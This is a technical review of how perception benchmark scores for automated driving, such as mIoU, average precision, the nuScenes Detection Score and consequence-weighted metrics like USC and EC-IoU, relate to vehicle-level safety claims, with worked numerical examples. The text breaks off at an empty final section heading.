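# The gap between perception metrics and system-level safety claims in automated driving

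## Component scores, module criteria and system claims

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle without a human at the controls. It perceives the road mostly through machine-learned models, which are programs trained on examples instead of written as rules by an engineer. Developers score these models on labelled images and laser scans, measuring, for example, the share of pedestrians found or the overlap between a predicted outline and the true one. Safety claims are about the whole vehicle in traffic, for example how many crashes it will have per million kilometres. The central question is which claims about the vehicle a perception score can support.

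### From the sensors to the brakes

Automated vehicles typically carry at least cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how these vehicles usually process the sensor data. Perception software fuses the raw data into a world model, in most cases a list of nearby road users with their positions, sizes, speeds and classes. The planner uses that list to choose the vehicle's path and speed. Controllers then turn the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

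Cameras and lidar deliver data in frames, which are snapshots taken many times a second. A detector processes each frame separately. A tracker then links the detections from successive frames into one trajectory per road user, so the system can keep track of a car that goes undetected in a single frame.

Perception depends on machine learning more than the rest of the system does, although Hoss and colleagues describe perception software as a mixture of conventional code and trained components. The planner may be learned too. Sensing and decision making both usually rely on machine learning, according to Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Some developers train a single network to turn sensor data into a driving path, which may leave no object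 list for a tester to check.

Where a perception module passes the planner a list of objects, the list can omit an object or describe one wrongly, for example by giving too low a speed or classifying a pedestrian as a cyclist. The vehicle can then hit someone even if the planner works flawlessly.

### Object detection and semantic segmentation

In object detection, a common perception task in this field, the model outputs a two- or three-dimensional box around each object, with a category and a confidence value, as Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* explains. Testers score the model by comparing these boxes with a reference list of the objects that were actually present. Hoss's *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) gives the standard terms: a true positive is a reported object that matches a reference object, a false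 positive is a reported object that matches none, and a false negative is a reference object that the system failed to report. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), the detector's job also includes classifying and localising an object within a few frames of the object becoming large enough to see.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pavement, vehicle or person, to every pixel of an image. It outlines regions, which suits surfaces such as the drivable road, but on its own it does not separate two pedestrians standing close together. Its scores also relate less directly to what the planner uses. Hoss and colleagues point out that pixel labels in a camera image provide no reference for checking the world model, which gives objects' positions on the ground in metres.

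### Three levels of statement

Statements about perception and safety fall into three levels, and much confusion comes from treating a statement at one level as if it were at another. In the table, the traffic-light figure and the crash rate are sample claims from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The pedestrian requirement comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020).

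| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component metric | A learned model's output on labelled data | A detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them |
| Module criterion | The largest error that perception may make in a given situation | Perception must place pedestrians at a crossing within 50 cm of their true position |
| System claim | The whole vehicle in traffic | At most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence |

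The 87% comes from tests of YOLOv3, a fast camera-based detector, on traffic-light images. It had a recall of at least 0.87 (the share of labelled lights that it found) and a precision of at least 0.85 (the share of its reported lights that were real). The sample claim differs slightly from this measurement because it counts images rather than lights. The origin of the images matters more. Bloomfield and colleagues review a related experiment in which developers trained a YOLO detector on sequences from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision, a summary of precision and recall, was 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American set and 0.55 on a Brazilian set. A component metric describes how a model performs on a particular data set, so the sample claim assumes that the test lights resemble those on the vehicle's actual roads.

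The crash rate is based on records of 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles of road testing, or about 79 per million miles. A disengagement is a moment when the automation hands over control or the safety driver takes it. The limit of 89 looks like a statistical upper bound on that rate, with every disengagement counted as a crash. This is a harsh way to count, since Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google and Waymo in which roughly one manual disengagement in five would have ended in a collision. Even so, meeting the limit would not show that a vehicle is safe. For conventional cars in the United States, they give about 2 crashes per million miles in one passage and 4.7 in another, so a vehicle could satisfy the sample claim and still crash some 19 to 45 times as often as human drivers do. They call their example claims "rather speculative" and use them to show how far the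 available measurements are from those that a safety argument needs.

Gauerhof and colleagues derived requirements for a learned pedestrian detector from a rule for the whole car, which is that it shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. In their example, a stereo camera above the rear-view mirror sends the detector 30 images a second. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five, and must place them within 50 cm of their actual position.

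These numbers are not equally well justified. The 50 metres is meant as the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h on a damp road, where the car loses about 20 km/h each second. Braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, so about half the distance is margin. The one-in-five allowance reflects limited computing power on board and a downstream component that ignores changes lasting a single frame. The 50 cm tolerance rests on a judgement that an error of that size leaves pedestrians a sufficient safety margin, not on an accident rate. A detector that meets the criterion has met a sensible engineering requirement, but the remaining collision rate per kilometre is still unknown.

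### Risk, exposure and the operational design domain

A system claim is a claim about risk. For a vehicle, risk is the expected harm per kilometre or per hour of driving, added up over the kinds of situation that the vehicle meets:

risk per km = sum over situations of (encounters per km × probability that an encounter ends in harm × severity of that harm)

Exposure is the number of encounters per kilometre. Suppose, for illustration, that a car passes an occupied crossing every 5 km and that perception errors cause a collision in one of every ten million such encounters. The car then averages one such collision per 50 million km. On a route with an occupied crossing every 500 metres, the rate is ten times higher, even though the detector and its scores are the same.

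Severity also depends on factors outside the detector. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe a car that turns left across oncoming traffic because it failed to detect an approaching vehicle. The severity of the crash depends on that vehicle's speed. They also note that exposure can depend on the design of the driving system, because developers who know that a detector performs poorly on busy roads can program the vehicle to avoid those roads.

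The operational design domain (ODD) limits which situations enter the sum. It is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as places, times of day, weather and types of road. Gauerhof and colleagues chose roads in the United Kingdom, daylight and variable weather, and they assumed for simplicity that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Narrowing the domain makes the range of inputs more manageable, but it also narrows the claim, since a crash rate for daylight driving does not cover driving at night. The vehicle also needs a way to avoid operating outside the domain.

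Safety engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, rather than of all risk. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and argues that some risk always remains because developers cannot foresee every situation on an open road. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that the vehicle stays below that level.

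### The safety case and its missing middle

*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is sufficiently safe under specified assumptions. In Bloomfield and colleagues' notation, the top claim ("the system is adequately safe") is too vague to test, so the safety case breaks it down into narrower claims until each one can rest directly on evidence such as test results. Each step needs a reason why the narrower claims together support the broader one.

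Salay and colleagues compared the two sample claims of Bloomfield and colleagues and observed that no part of the argument showed how the performance of the YOLOv3 detector affects the number of crashes. They found the pedestrian example of Gauerhof and colleagues compelling as an illustration, but noted that it lacked a general method for deriving component requirements from vehicle requirements. Salay and colleagues propose a linking argument based on the sequences of errors that would cause a crash. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty, listing the possibility that metrics fail to measure safety adequately among the reasons to doubt a safety case for a learned sensor.

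The traffic-light figure shows how much information the missing steps must add to the score. If a red light is in view for ten frames, a detector that misses 13% of lights could fail to see it in all ten at very different rates, depending on how the misses are distributed. If misses were independent from frame to frame, this would happen on about one in 700 million approaches. If they all came from lights of an unfamiliar design that the detector never recognized, it would happen on 13% of approaches.

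The safety effect of a perception error also depends on the rest of the vehicle. In the experiment with German, American and Brazilian training data, adding satellite positioning and a map of known lights let the system identify 96% of red lights within 100 metres. Most of the remaining errors were missed lights rather than red lights reported as green, and they were far more common at long range. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if a junction should have a light but the car detects none, the car could treat the light as red. A missed light would then cause an unnecessary stop instead of possibly sending the car into cross traffic.

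Troubitsyna and colleagues call a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction because safety is a property of the system, not of a learned component. Hoss and colleagues similarly argue that perception can at best be reliable, meaning that it meets its specification with some probability over time and under given conditions. Whether reliable perception makes the vehicle safe depends on whether its specification contains the right requirements.

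### Why developers want modular evidence

Even if safety is a property of the whole vehicle, developers have good reasons to use component tests for more than training models. Component tests reduce costs because a team can record raw sensor data once and run any number of perception algorithms on it afterwards. This is called open-loop testing because the algorithms' outputs do not influence the recorded drive. Hoss and colleagues explain that real recordings are worth reusing because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in ways that simulators struggle to reproduce. Component tests also help to locate faults. A bad route may come from the planning software or from bad sensor data, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that readers cannot tell which from California's public disengagement reports.

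Developers often retrain perception models, when they find useful new examples or when road conditions move away from the training data. Miles driven count towards a reliability claim only if the same version of the software did the driving, so retraining makes earlier test mileage unusable for that claim. More of a modular argument can be reused. In the scheme of Salay and colleagues, the argument's structure and test sets carry over to the retrained detector. Someone has to measure the detector's error rates again, but the limits higher up in the argument then follow by calculation.

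Developers would also like to reuse perception results when they change the planner. The main obstacle to this modular approach is that whether a perception error is dangerous generally depends on what the planner does with it. According to Hoss, it is typically unclear which false positives and false negatives lead to failures of the vehicle. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2020 for ways to test perception so as to "assess that an uncertain perception subsystem allows safe AV behavior", and found no settled method. One candidate was to inject errors into a closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next, and count the errors that lead to harm. Even a minor update to the planner would then require the team to recompute its perception metrics, which they judged impractical for software under continuous development. As an alternative, they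 describe a contract at the interface, under which the perception team guarantees a certain quality of world model and the planning team shows that its software drives safely whenever that guarantee holds.

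## What mIoU, average precision and object counts measure

A contract between the perception and planning teams needs a numerical measure of the world model's quality. Perception teams already have benchmark scores, nearly all of which combine counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives into one number. The scores differ considerably in how these are counted and combined.

### Overlap scores for segmentation

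In semantic segmentation the tester counts pixels. For the pedestrian class, a true positive (TP) is a pixel that both the label and the model assign to a pedestrian. A false positive (FP) is a pixel that only the model assigns to one, and a false negative (FN) is a pixel that only the label does. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area where label and prediction overlap by the area that they cover together:

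IoU = overlap / union = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the plain average over the K classes:

mIoU = (IoU of class 1 + ... + IoU of class K) / K

Each class is scored separately because a score over all pixels can hide poor results on a rare but important class (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*). A street image is mostly road, buildings and sky, so a model could label almost every pixel correctly and still miss every pedestrian.

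Even within one class, a metric can hide differences between models, as in this constructed example. A test set holds 1,000 pedestrians, each a rectangle 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high. Model A finds all of them but draws every outline one pixel too tight on each side, so it marks 18 × 48 = 864 of each pedestrian's 1,000 pixels. Model B outlines 950 pedestrians perfectly and misses the other 50 entirely. Neither model marks any other pixel as a pedestrian.

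Model A's class IoU is 864,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.864, and Model B's is 950,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.95. Model B scores higher even though it misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians. Model A misses only a border around each person, which is 3.5 cm wide on someone 1.75 metres tall and hardly matters to a planner. Averaging over classes makes Model B's misses even harder to see, because with 19 classes they lower the mIoU by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

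IoU also weights people by their size in the image. A pedestrian at a fifth of the distance covers 25 times as many pixels, so missing that person lowers IoU as much as missing 25 distant ones. This weighting is partly appropriate for assessing safety, since nearby people are usually in more danger. But a child half hidden behind a parked car covers few pixels even when close, so IoU gives that child little weight.

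### Precision, recall and average precision

In object detection the unit is the object. Two ratios summarise the tallies:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Testers often combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Developers choose a confidence threshold below which the system discards boxes. Lowering the threshold lets more real objects through, usually along with more false alarms. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence, works down the list, and plots precision against recall. AP is the area under that curve:

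AP = sum over the ranked boxes of (gain in recall × precision at that point)

Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector reports five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, and the precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.69. The missed fourth pedestrian adds nothing to the sum. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP across all classes.

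Average precision depends on a rule for when a predicted box matches an object, and the main benchmarks use different rules. On KITTI, an older driving data set, a match requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians. *CenterNet3D*, a 2020 paper on a lidar detector, reports that KITTI grades objects as easy, moderate or hard by their size and how much of them is hidden or cut off, and that testers sample the precision-recall curve at 40 levels of recall.

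The larger nuScenes data set, recorded in Boston and Singapore, uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground. The paper that introduced it, *nuScenes* (2019), explains that a small position error can leave a thin object such as a pedestrian or bicycle with no overlap at all. The benchmark computes AP for matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results:

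mAP = average of AP over all classes and all four distances

It also ignores the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because they are noisy. In Gauerhof and colleagues' example, perception had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and only the strictest of the four matching distances is that small. At the largest distance, a box in the middle of the lane can match a person standing on the pavement. The matching also treats a box placed too close to the car the same as one placed too far away.

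The choice of matching rule can affect how detectors rank. The nuScenes paper applied the KITTI rule to its own dataset, and all the methods it compared scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked. When it instead matched detections to objects within a centre distance of 2 metres, the camera-based detector MonoDIS beat both lidar detectors on bicycles.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

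mAP contains no information about speed or heading, which a planner needs. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) therefore adds five errors, which testers measure on the matched objects only. They are the errors in position (metres), size (one minus the IoU of the aligned boxes), orientation (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing (one minus the accuracy):

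NDS = [5 × mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

Half of the score thus comes from finding objects and half from describing them. *nuScenes* compares MonoDIS with PointPillars, a fast lidar-based detector:

| | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| Position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Velocity error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| AP for cars | 68.4% | 47.8% |
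| AP for pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| AP for traffic cones | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| AP for bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |

The two mAPs are almost identical, yet PointPillars barely detected bicycles. Its NDS is still clearly higher, mainly because it estimated position and velocity more accurately. Both models date from 2019 and current ones score far higher, but mAP is still averaged across classes in the same way.

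The formula also caps each error at 1. MonoDIS earned no points for velocity with an error of 1.55 m/s, and it would also have earned none with an error of 15 m/s. The benchmark measures errors only on matched objects, so a missed object does not affect these five terms unless recall for its class is so low that the benchmark sets the errors to 1.

### One threshold on the road

AP averages over all confidence thresholds, but a vehicle drives with the threshold or set of thresholds its developers chose. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, measured the effect of this choice. They trained PointPillars on a Lyft data set and counted misses and false alarms only where an object could soon endanger the car, which meant on the road, up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. Any overlap between box and label counted as a detection. The F1 column below is calculated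 from their counts.

| Confidence threshold | Missed objects (of 3,046) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 0.962 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 0.978 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 0.984 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 0.902 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly changes the F1 score, but it increases the number of missed objects from 34 to 90. The score stays nearly level because false alarms fall by 36, and F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight.

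In one scene, moving the threshold by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly in front of the vehicle. Any overlap with the truck would have counted as a match, so strict matching cannot explain the miss. Losing that one truck changes the recall in the table by 0.03 percentage points. Buerkle and colleagues present only this case and do not say how often it happens. At a threshold of 0.3, they judge that most of the missed objects were partly hidden and should not cause a safety problem, but one was a cyclist in plain view.

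AP depends only on the order of the boxes, so it does not change when confidence scores shift but the order stays the same. Suppose retraining lowers the scores in this way, so that every box that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.3. AP stays the same, but if the developers leave the threshold at 0.3, the detector now misses 90 objects instead of 34.

Buerkle and colleagues added a monitor that checks the object list against the raw lidar points. The combination missed four objects at every threshold and produced 58 to 179 false alarms.

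### Counting robustly recognised objects

Because averages are hard to interpret, it is tempting to report a plain count: this many objects, recognised reliably. A natural definition counts an object only if the detector finds it under every one of a stated set of disturbances, such as rain, glare and sensor noise:

robust share = labelled objects found under every disturbance / all labelled objects

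There is no standard definition, however, and published studies count different things. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) reports a retention rate, the share of detections on clean data that remain under a given disturbance. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) reports the share that disappears. Research on attacks uses certified recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector provably still finds when an attacker places a patch of a given size in the image. These figures are not interchangeable, and each depends on four choices.

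**The disturbances.** Lambertenghi and colleagues altered a lidar recording from a street with parked cars in 31 ways, including four different simulations of snow. At their worst settings, the four left 94%, 81%, 39% and 33% of the original detections in place. A claim that a detector "recognises 90% of objects in snow" would be true or badly wrong depending on the snow model. (This detector groups lidar points by fixed rules instead of learning, but the same ambiguity arises with a learned one.)

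Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari tested six learned lidar detectors on KITTI. Moving half of an object's points slightly in random directions had no significant effect. Moving half of them towards the object's centre cut the mAP to around 75% of its original value, and removing the outermost half cut it to below 50%.

Separate results for each disturbance also do not determine the share of objects detected under all of them. If 90% of objects are still detected in a rain test and 90% in a glare test, the share detected in both can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. With ten disturbances that each leave 95% of objects detected, the range is 50% to 95%. To find the actual share, testers have to track each object through all the tests. Each added disturbance can lower that share or leave it unchanged.

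The number of pedestrians a model misses depends on how much overlap counts as a match. Brüggemann and colleagues ran a segmentation network on 50 synthetic street images containing 893 pedestrians. The network scores 83.5% mIoU on Cityscapes, a benchmark of real urban scenes, but it left 244 of the pedestrians without any correct overlap. If a pedestrian counts as found only when the overlap score exceeds 50%, the network missed 659, and at 90% it missed 868. In the constructed example, Model A finds all 1,000 pedestrians and Model B finds 950 when the threshold is 50%, but Model A finds none when it is 90%.

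In the tests on KITTI without disturbances, the six detectors missed 25% to 31% of cars when a match required an IoU of 0.7. They missed 11% to 15% of all objects when an IoU of 0.5 was enough and the class did not have to match, even though this count includes pedestrians and cyclists, whom they missed far more often than cars. A disturbance test also needs a rule for deciding whether two boxes belong to the same object. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) uses the KITTI IoU thresholds to decide whether an obstacle is detected, but a threshold of only 0.25 to match it between the clean and disturbed data.

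The number of objects counted as robustly recognised depends on the confidence threshold. If rain lowers the confidence of a detection from 0.6 to 0.35, the object is robustly recognised at a threshold of 0.3 but lost at 0.4. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari used a threshold of 0.1, which keeps low-confidence detections but also lets many false alarms through. A count of robustly recognised objects therefore means little without the number of false alarms at the same threshold.

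A retention rate counts only the objects a detector found in good conditions, so missing the difficult cases from the start can raise it. Suppose that, of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, one detector finds 900 in dry weather and 810 of those in rain. Its retention rate is 90%, and it recognises 81% of all pedestrians in both conditions. A second detector finds only the 500 easiest in dry weather and 475 of those in rain. Its retention rate is 95%, but it recognises only 47.5% of all pedestrians in both conditions.

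When recall is calculated over all labelled objects, it depends on which objects the annotators labelled. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence against patches that hide objects, attributes its low certified recall to object size, because 44.6% of the objects in KITTI are smaller than the 32 × 32 pixel patch in the test. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because a patch with a sixteenth of the area raised certified recall by less than 3%. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), another such defence, gives stronger guarantees when the patch lies beside the object than when it covers part of it. It also has higher certified recall when the underlying detector finds more objects.

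The share of pedestrians missed also depends on distance. Of the 893 pedestrians in the synthetic images, the network missed 27% entirely. Among the 305 in the zone that a car could reach within 50 metres, it missed 15, or 5%. In the nearest zone, 12.5 metres long, it missed one of 32. The same output could be used to claim that the network misses about a quarter of all pedestrians or that it misses hardly any who matter, though 32 people are far too few to establish the second claim.

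### Labels and rules decide what counts as an error

Hoss compiled a checklist of the decisions that turn a recording into true positives, false positives and false negatives. The main ones are these:

| Decision | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Field of view of the reference | If the reference sensors see farther than the vehicle's, pedestrians beyond the vehicle's range become misses |
| Hidden objects | A cyclist behind a truck is a miss, or drops out of the test |
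| Relevant area | A pedestrian far from the road does not count, even if running towards it |
| Labelling instructions | Annotators decide how to label an object that is partly hidden |
| Matching distance | A truck of which the detector reports only the rear may fail to match |
| Number of matches allowed | One box between two cyclists counts as one hit and one miss, or as two hits |
| Class | A cyclist reported as a pedestrian is a hit with a wrong label, or a miss plus a false alarm |
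| Time | A single missed frame, or a detection that arrives late, may or may not count |

The truck in the fifth row can count as two errors, a missed truck and a false object, although a car driving behind it needs only the position of its rear end. Conversely, a detection can match perfectly but have the wrong speed, so Hoss points out that even a test with no false positives or false negatives would not be enough to show that perception is safe.

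Exclusions can remove cases that a safety engineer would ask about. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that the nuScenes protocol leaves out labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, and counts roughly 122,000 remaining objects within range in the validation set. This is fair to a software team, whose program cannot be expected to find objects that the lidar and radar never registered, but the vehicle could still hit those objects.

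Missing labels have the reverse effect, because correct detections of unlabelled objects count as errors. KITTI labels only objects visible in the camera image, while a lidar detector also reports objects outside the image. Between 39% and 76% of the objects the six detectors reported matched no label. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari attribute these high figures to the missing labels and note that the low confidence threshold made the detectors report objects very readily.

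People also have to write the labels, and the nuScenes instructions tell them to use their "best judgment" about an object's box. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is, and they cite work that found labelling errors in both public and private driving data. Hoss concludes that nobody can define these errors fully objectively, and that statistics about them can support a safety case only if the tester states the rules clearly. He admits that his own earlier study, which used a camera drone as the reference, left out several such details.

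### What an average removes

Abrecht and colleagues list "Safety-Agnostic Performance Evaluation" among fourteen safety concerns about learned perception. They object that testers usually rely on averages such as false negative rates and mIoU, which compare predictions with labels without regard to how much each object matters for driving. If a test set contains mostly large, fully visible objects, these averages also hide failures on the few hard cases. Abrecht and colleagues also note that a late prediction can do as much damage as a wrong one, and an accuracy score may not include the delay.

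Model B's 50 misses give a class IoU of 0.95 regardless of whom the model missed, where, or for how long. If the test images come from video, the model could have missed 50 people for one frame each, or one person for 50 frames in a row, which is more than a second and a half at 30 frames per second. The missed people could be far down a side street or on the crossing ahead. The misses could be spread evenly over the test set, or they could all be of people in wheelchairs or people walking at dusk. Testers usually know which image and label each miss belongs to, but they leave this information out when they publish only the average.

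Not every missed detection endangers someone, because the rest of the vehicle may compensate for it. An average score can therefore understate safety as well as overstate it.

One remedy is to report results by slice, meaning separately for groups such as pedestrians at night or people using wheelchairs. Abrecht and colleagues recommend this, along with test sets built around difficult situations. Slicing recovers some of the lost information, but each slice contains fewer examples, so its result is less certain. Someone also has to think of the relevant groups beforehand.

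### Comparing models and catching regressions

These scores work well for comparing detectors, which is what benchmark designers intended. If two detectors run on the same images under the same matching rules, many faults of the test affect both, so the difference between their scores is easier to trust than either score alone. The nuScenes team compared scores in this way to test whether a detector benefits from using several successive lidar scans at once. Going from one scan to ten raised the NDS of PointPillars from 31.8% to 44.8% and cut its velocity error from 1.21 to 0.30 m/s, with most of the gain already present at five scans. Engineers can use such a result to choose a design without knowing crash rates.

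How detectors rank can depend on the amount of training data and on the metric. PointPillars did about as well as a simple camera-based detector when both had as little training data as KITTI offers, and clearly better only when both had more. In the tests by Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, the detector with the highest mAP did not miss the fewest objects, although the margins were small.

The scores also help catch regressions, which are abilities that a model loses when developers change it. A team can run every retrained model on a fixed test set within hours and investigate any drop before the software reaches a vehicle. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, suggest deliberately disturbing the test data so that the same scores also measure robustness. A regression check finds more if it compares the models class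 by class, at the confidence threshold that the vehicle will use. It also finds more if it lists the individual objects that the old model found and the new one misses, because losing one truck changes recall by only hundredths of a percentage point.

A test set gradually becomes less informative as developers reuse it, because they keep the changes that happen to score well on it. Abrecht and colleagues cite research on image classifiers which found that this reuse can make measured performance unreliable without necessarily leading teams to choose the wrong model. A benchmark can therefore still rank detectors correctly when its scores no longer accurately estimate how often those detectors fail on new images.

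## Scores that weight errors by their consequences

IoU and average precision do not depend on where an error lies relative to the automated car. Suppose a stationary car 4 metres long is straight ahead, and a detector reports a box of the right size but 1 metre too near. The box and the car overlap for 3 metres and together cover 5 metres, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. A box 1 metre too far away has the same IoU. The near box would make the planner stop a metre early, while the far box would make it treat the rear metre of the stationary car as empty road.

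Researchers have proposed two kinds of score that weight perception errors by their consequences. Geometric scores use the position and motion of each object relative to the automated car. Planner-based scores measure how the detections affect a planner's decisions. Testers can compute both kinds open-loop, from recorded data.

### Covering the obstacle

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) proposes a containment criterion for pedestrian detection in camera images, under which a detection is safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. The paper assumes a planner that never enters a predicted box but keeps no margin around it. Such a planner could hit a pedestrian who extends beyond the box even if the IoU is above 0.5, but could not hit one inside a box so large that the IoU is below 0.5.

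A simple way to help predicted boxes meet the containment criterion is to enlarge them. Developers measure how much wider and taller each predicted box in the training images would have to be to cover its label, and on the road the software enlarges every box by the largest factors found. In Cheng and colleagues' example, these factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so each enlarged box has 2.28 times the area. A box that had matched its label perfectly would then have an IoU of 0.44, below the common matching threshold of 0.5, but it would still be safe by the containment criterion.

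Cheng and colleagues also wrote out the safety argument as logical formulas and checked it with a theorem prover. They started from the premises that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data and that the training data represent the operational design domain. These premises were not enough to prove that the boxes cover every pedestrian in that domain. The proof also needed the premise that the labels contain the pedestrians, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. It still relied on what they call an "extremely strong" form of representativeness, under which whatever holds for all the training images holds throughout the domain, and no finite set of images can establish that. Enlarging the boxes also doesn't help when the detector reports no box for a pedestrian.

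### Distance as well as coverage

A predicted box can cover an object in the camera image and still be too far away, if it is large enough. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) therefore require the box to cover the object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. They ignore the object's far side because an approaching car would hit the near side.

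Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, call these requirements Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) and score them with two ratios:

IoGT = overlap of the two boxes in the camera view / area of the true box in that view

ADR = geometric mean, over three points, of min(1, true distance / predicted distance)

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT stands for intersection over ground truth, where the ground truth is the labelled box, and ADR for average distance ratio. The three points are the corner nearest the car and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. (The printed formula has a maximum where its explanation requires a minimum.)

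Neither ratio falls when a box is too large or too near. A detector could therefore earn a perfect USC by placing every box directly in front of the car, which could then never move. For this reason, Liao and colleagues advised in 2022 that testers keep using accuracy metrics as well. The combined score is

NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

where mAUSC is the average USC over matched objects, taken class by class and then across classes. A missed pedestrian has no matching box and so affects this score mainly through the NDS half, which gives a nearby pedestrian no more weight than a distant one of the same class.

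USC also cannot rank two boxes that both meet its requirements. For finer comparisons, Liao and colleagues define ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), "ego" being the usual term for the automated vehicle itself. It gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the car:

weight of a point = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted area of true box + area of predicted box − area of overlap)

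With α = 0 this is the ordinary IoU, and larger values of α give the near side more weight. The table shows scores calculated from the formulas, with α = 2, for the car in the opening example when its rear is 10 or 40 metres away.

| Distance and error | IoU | USC | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, box 1 m too near | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 10 m, box 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 40 m, box 1 m too near | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
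| 40 m, box 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

At 40 metres, EC-IoU hardly distinguishes between the two errors. That may be reasonable in a town, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 50 metres to stop even under hard braking. Neither USC nor EC-IoU includes speed.

Both scores also evaluate each frame separately, but an error that is safe in one frame can cause tracking errors over several. Suppose a detector running at 10 frames a second places a stationary car 1 metre too near in one frame and correctly in the next. From these two positions alone, a tracker would calculate that the car is moving away at 10 m/s. Liao and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2022 but left it out of scope. They also treated the automated vehicle as a point and assumed that the labels were perfect.

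In the 2026 comparison on nuScenes, some detectors with good conventional scores did less well on USC, including PGD, which uses cameras, and BEVFusion, which can combine cameras and lidar. Camera-based detectors as a group trailed by less under USC than under IoU because USC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near.

The value of such a score is clearer in a test of a detector that combined lidar data from a car with data from a roadside lidar at an intersection near Munich. With ordinary IoU matching, adding the roadside lidar raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. With EC-IoU matching, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. Liao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the combined detector placing boxes slightly too far from the car. When both the car and the intersection used cameras as well as lidar, most of the gain remained (60.9% to 68.4%).

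Developers can also train with EC-IoU. Liao and colleagues gave two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, six extra rounds of training with either the ordinary objective or EC-IoU. Averaged over three runs, the best EC-IoU version of PGD had an NDS-USC of 65.4%, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary objective. For PETR, the scores were 64.8% and 64.1%. The mAP also rose slightly, so the safer placement did not reduce accuracy, but the gains were small. The group has also compared NDS-USC with simulated collision rates and used EC-IoU to train SparseDrive, a model that plans a path directly from camera images.

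### Adding speed and severity

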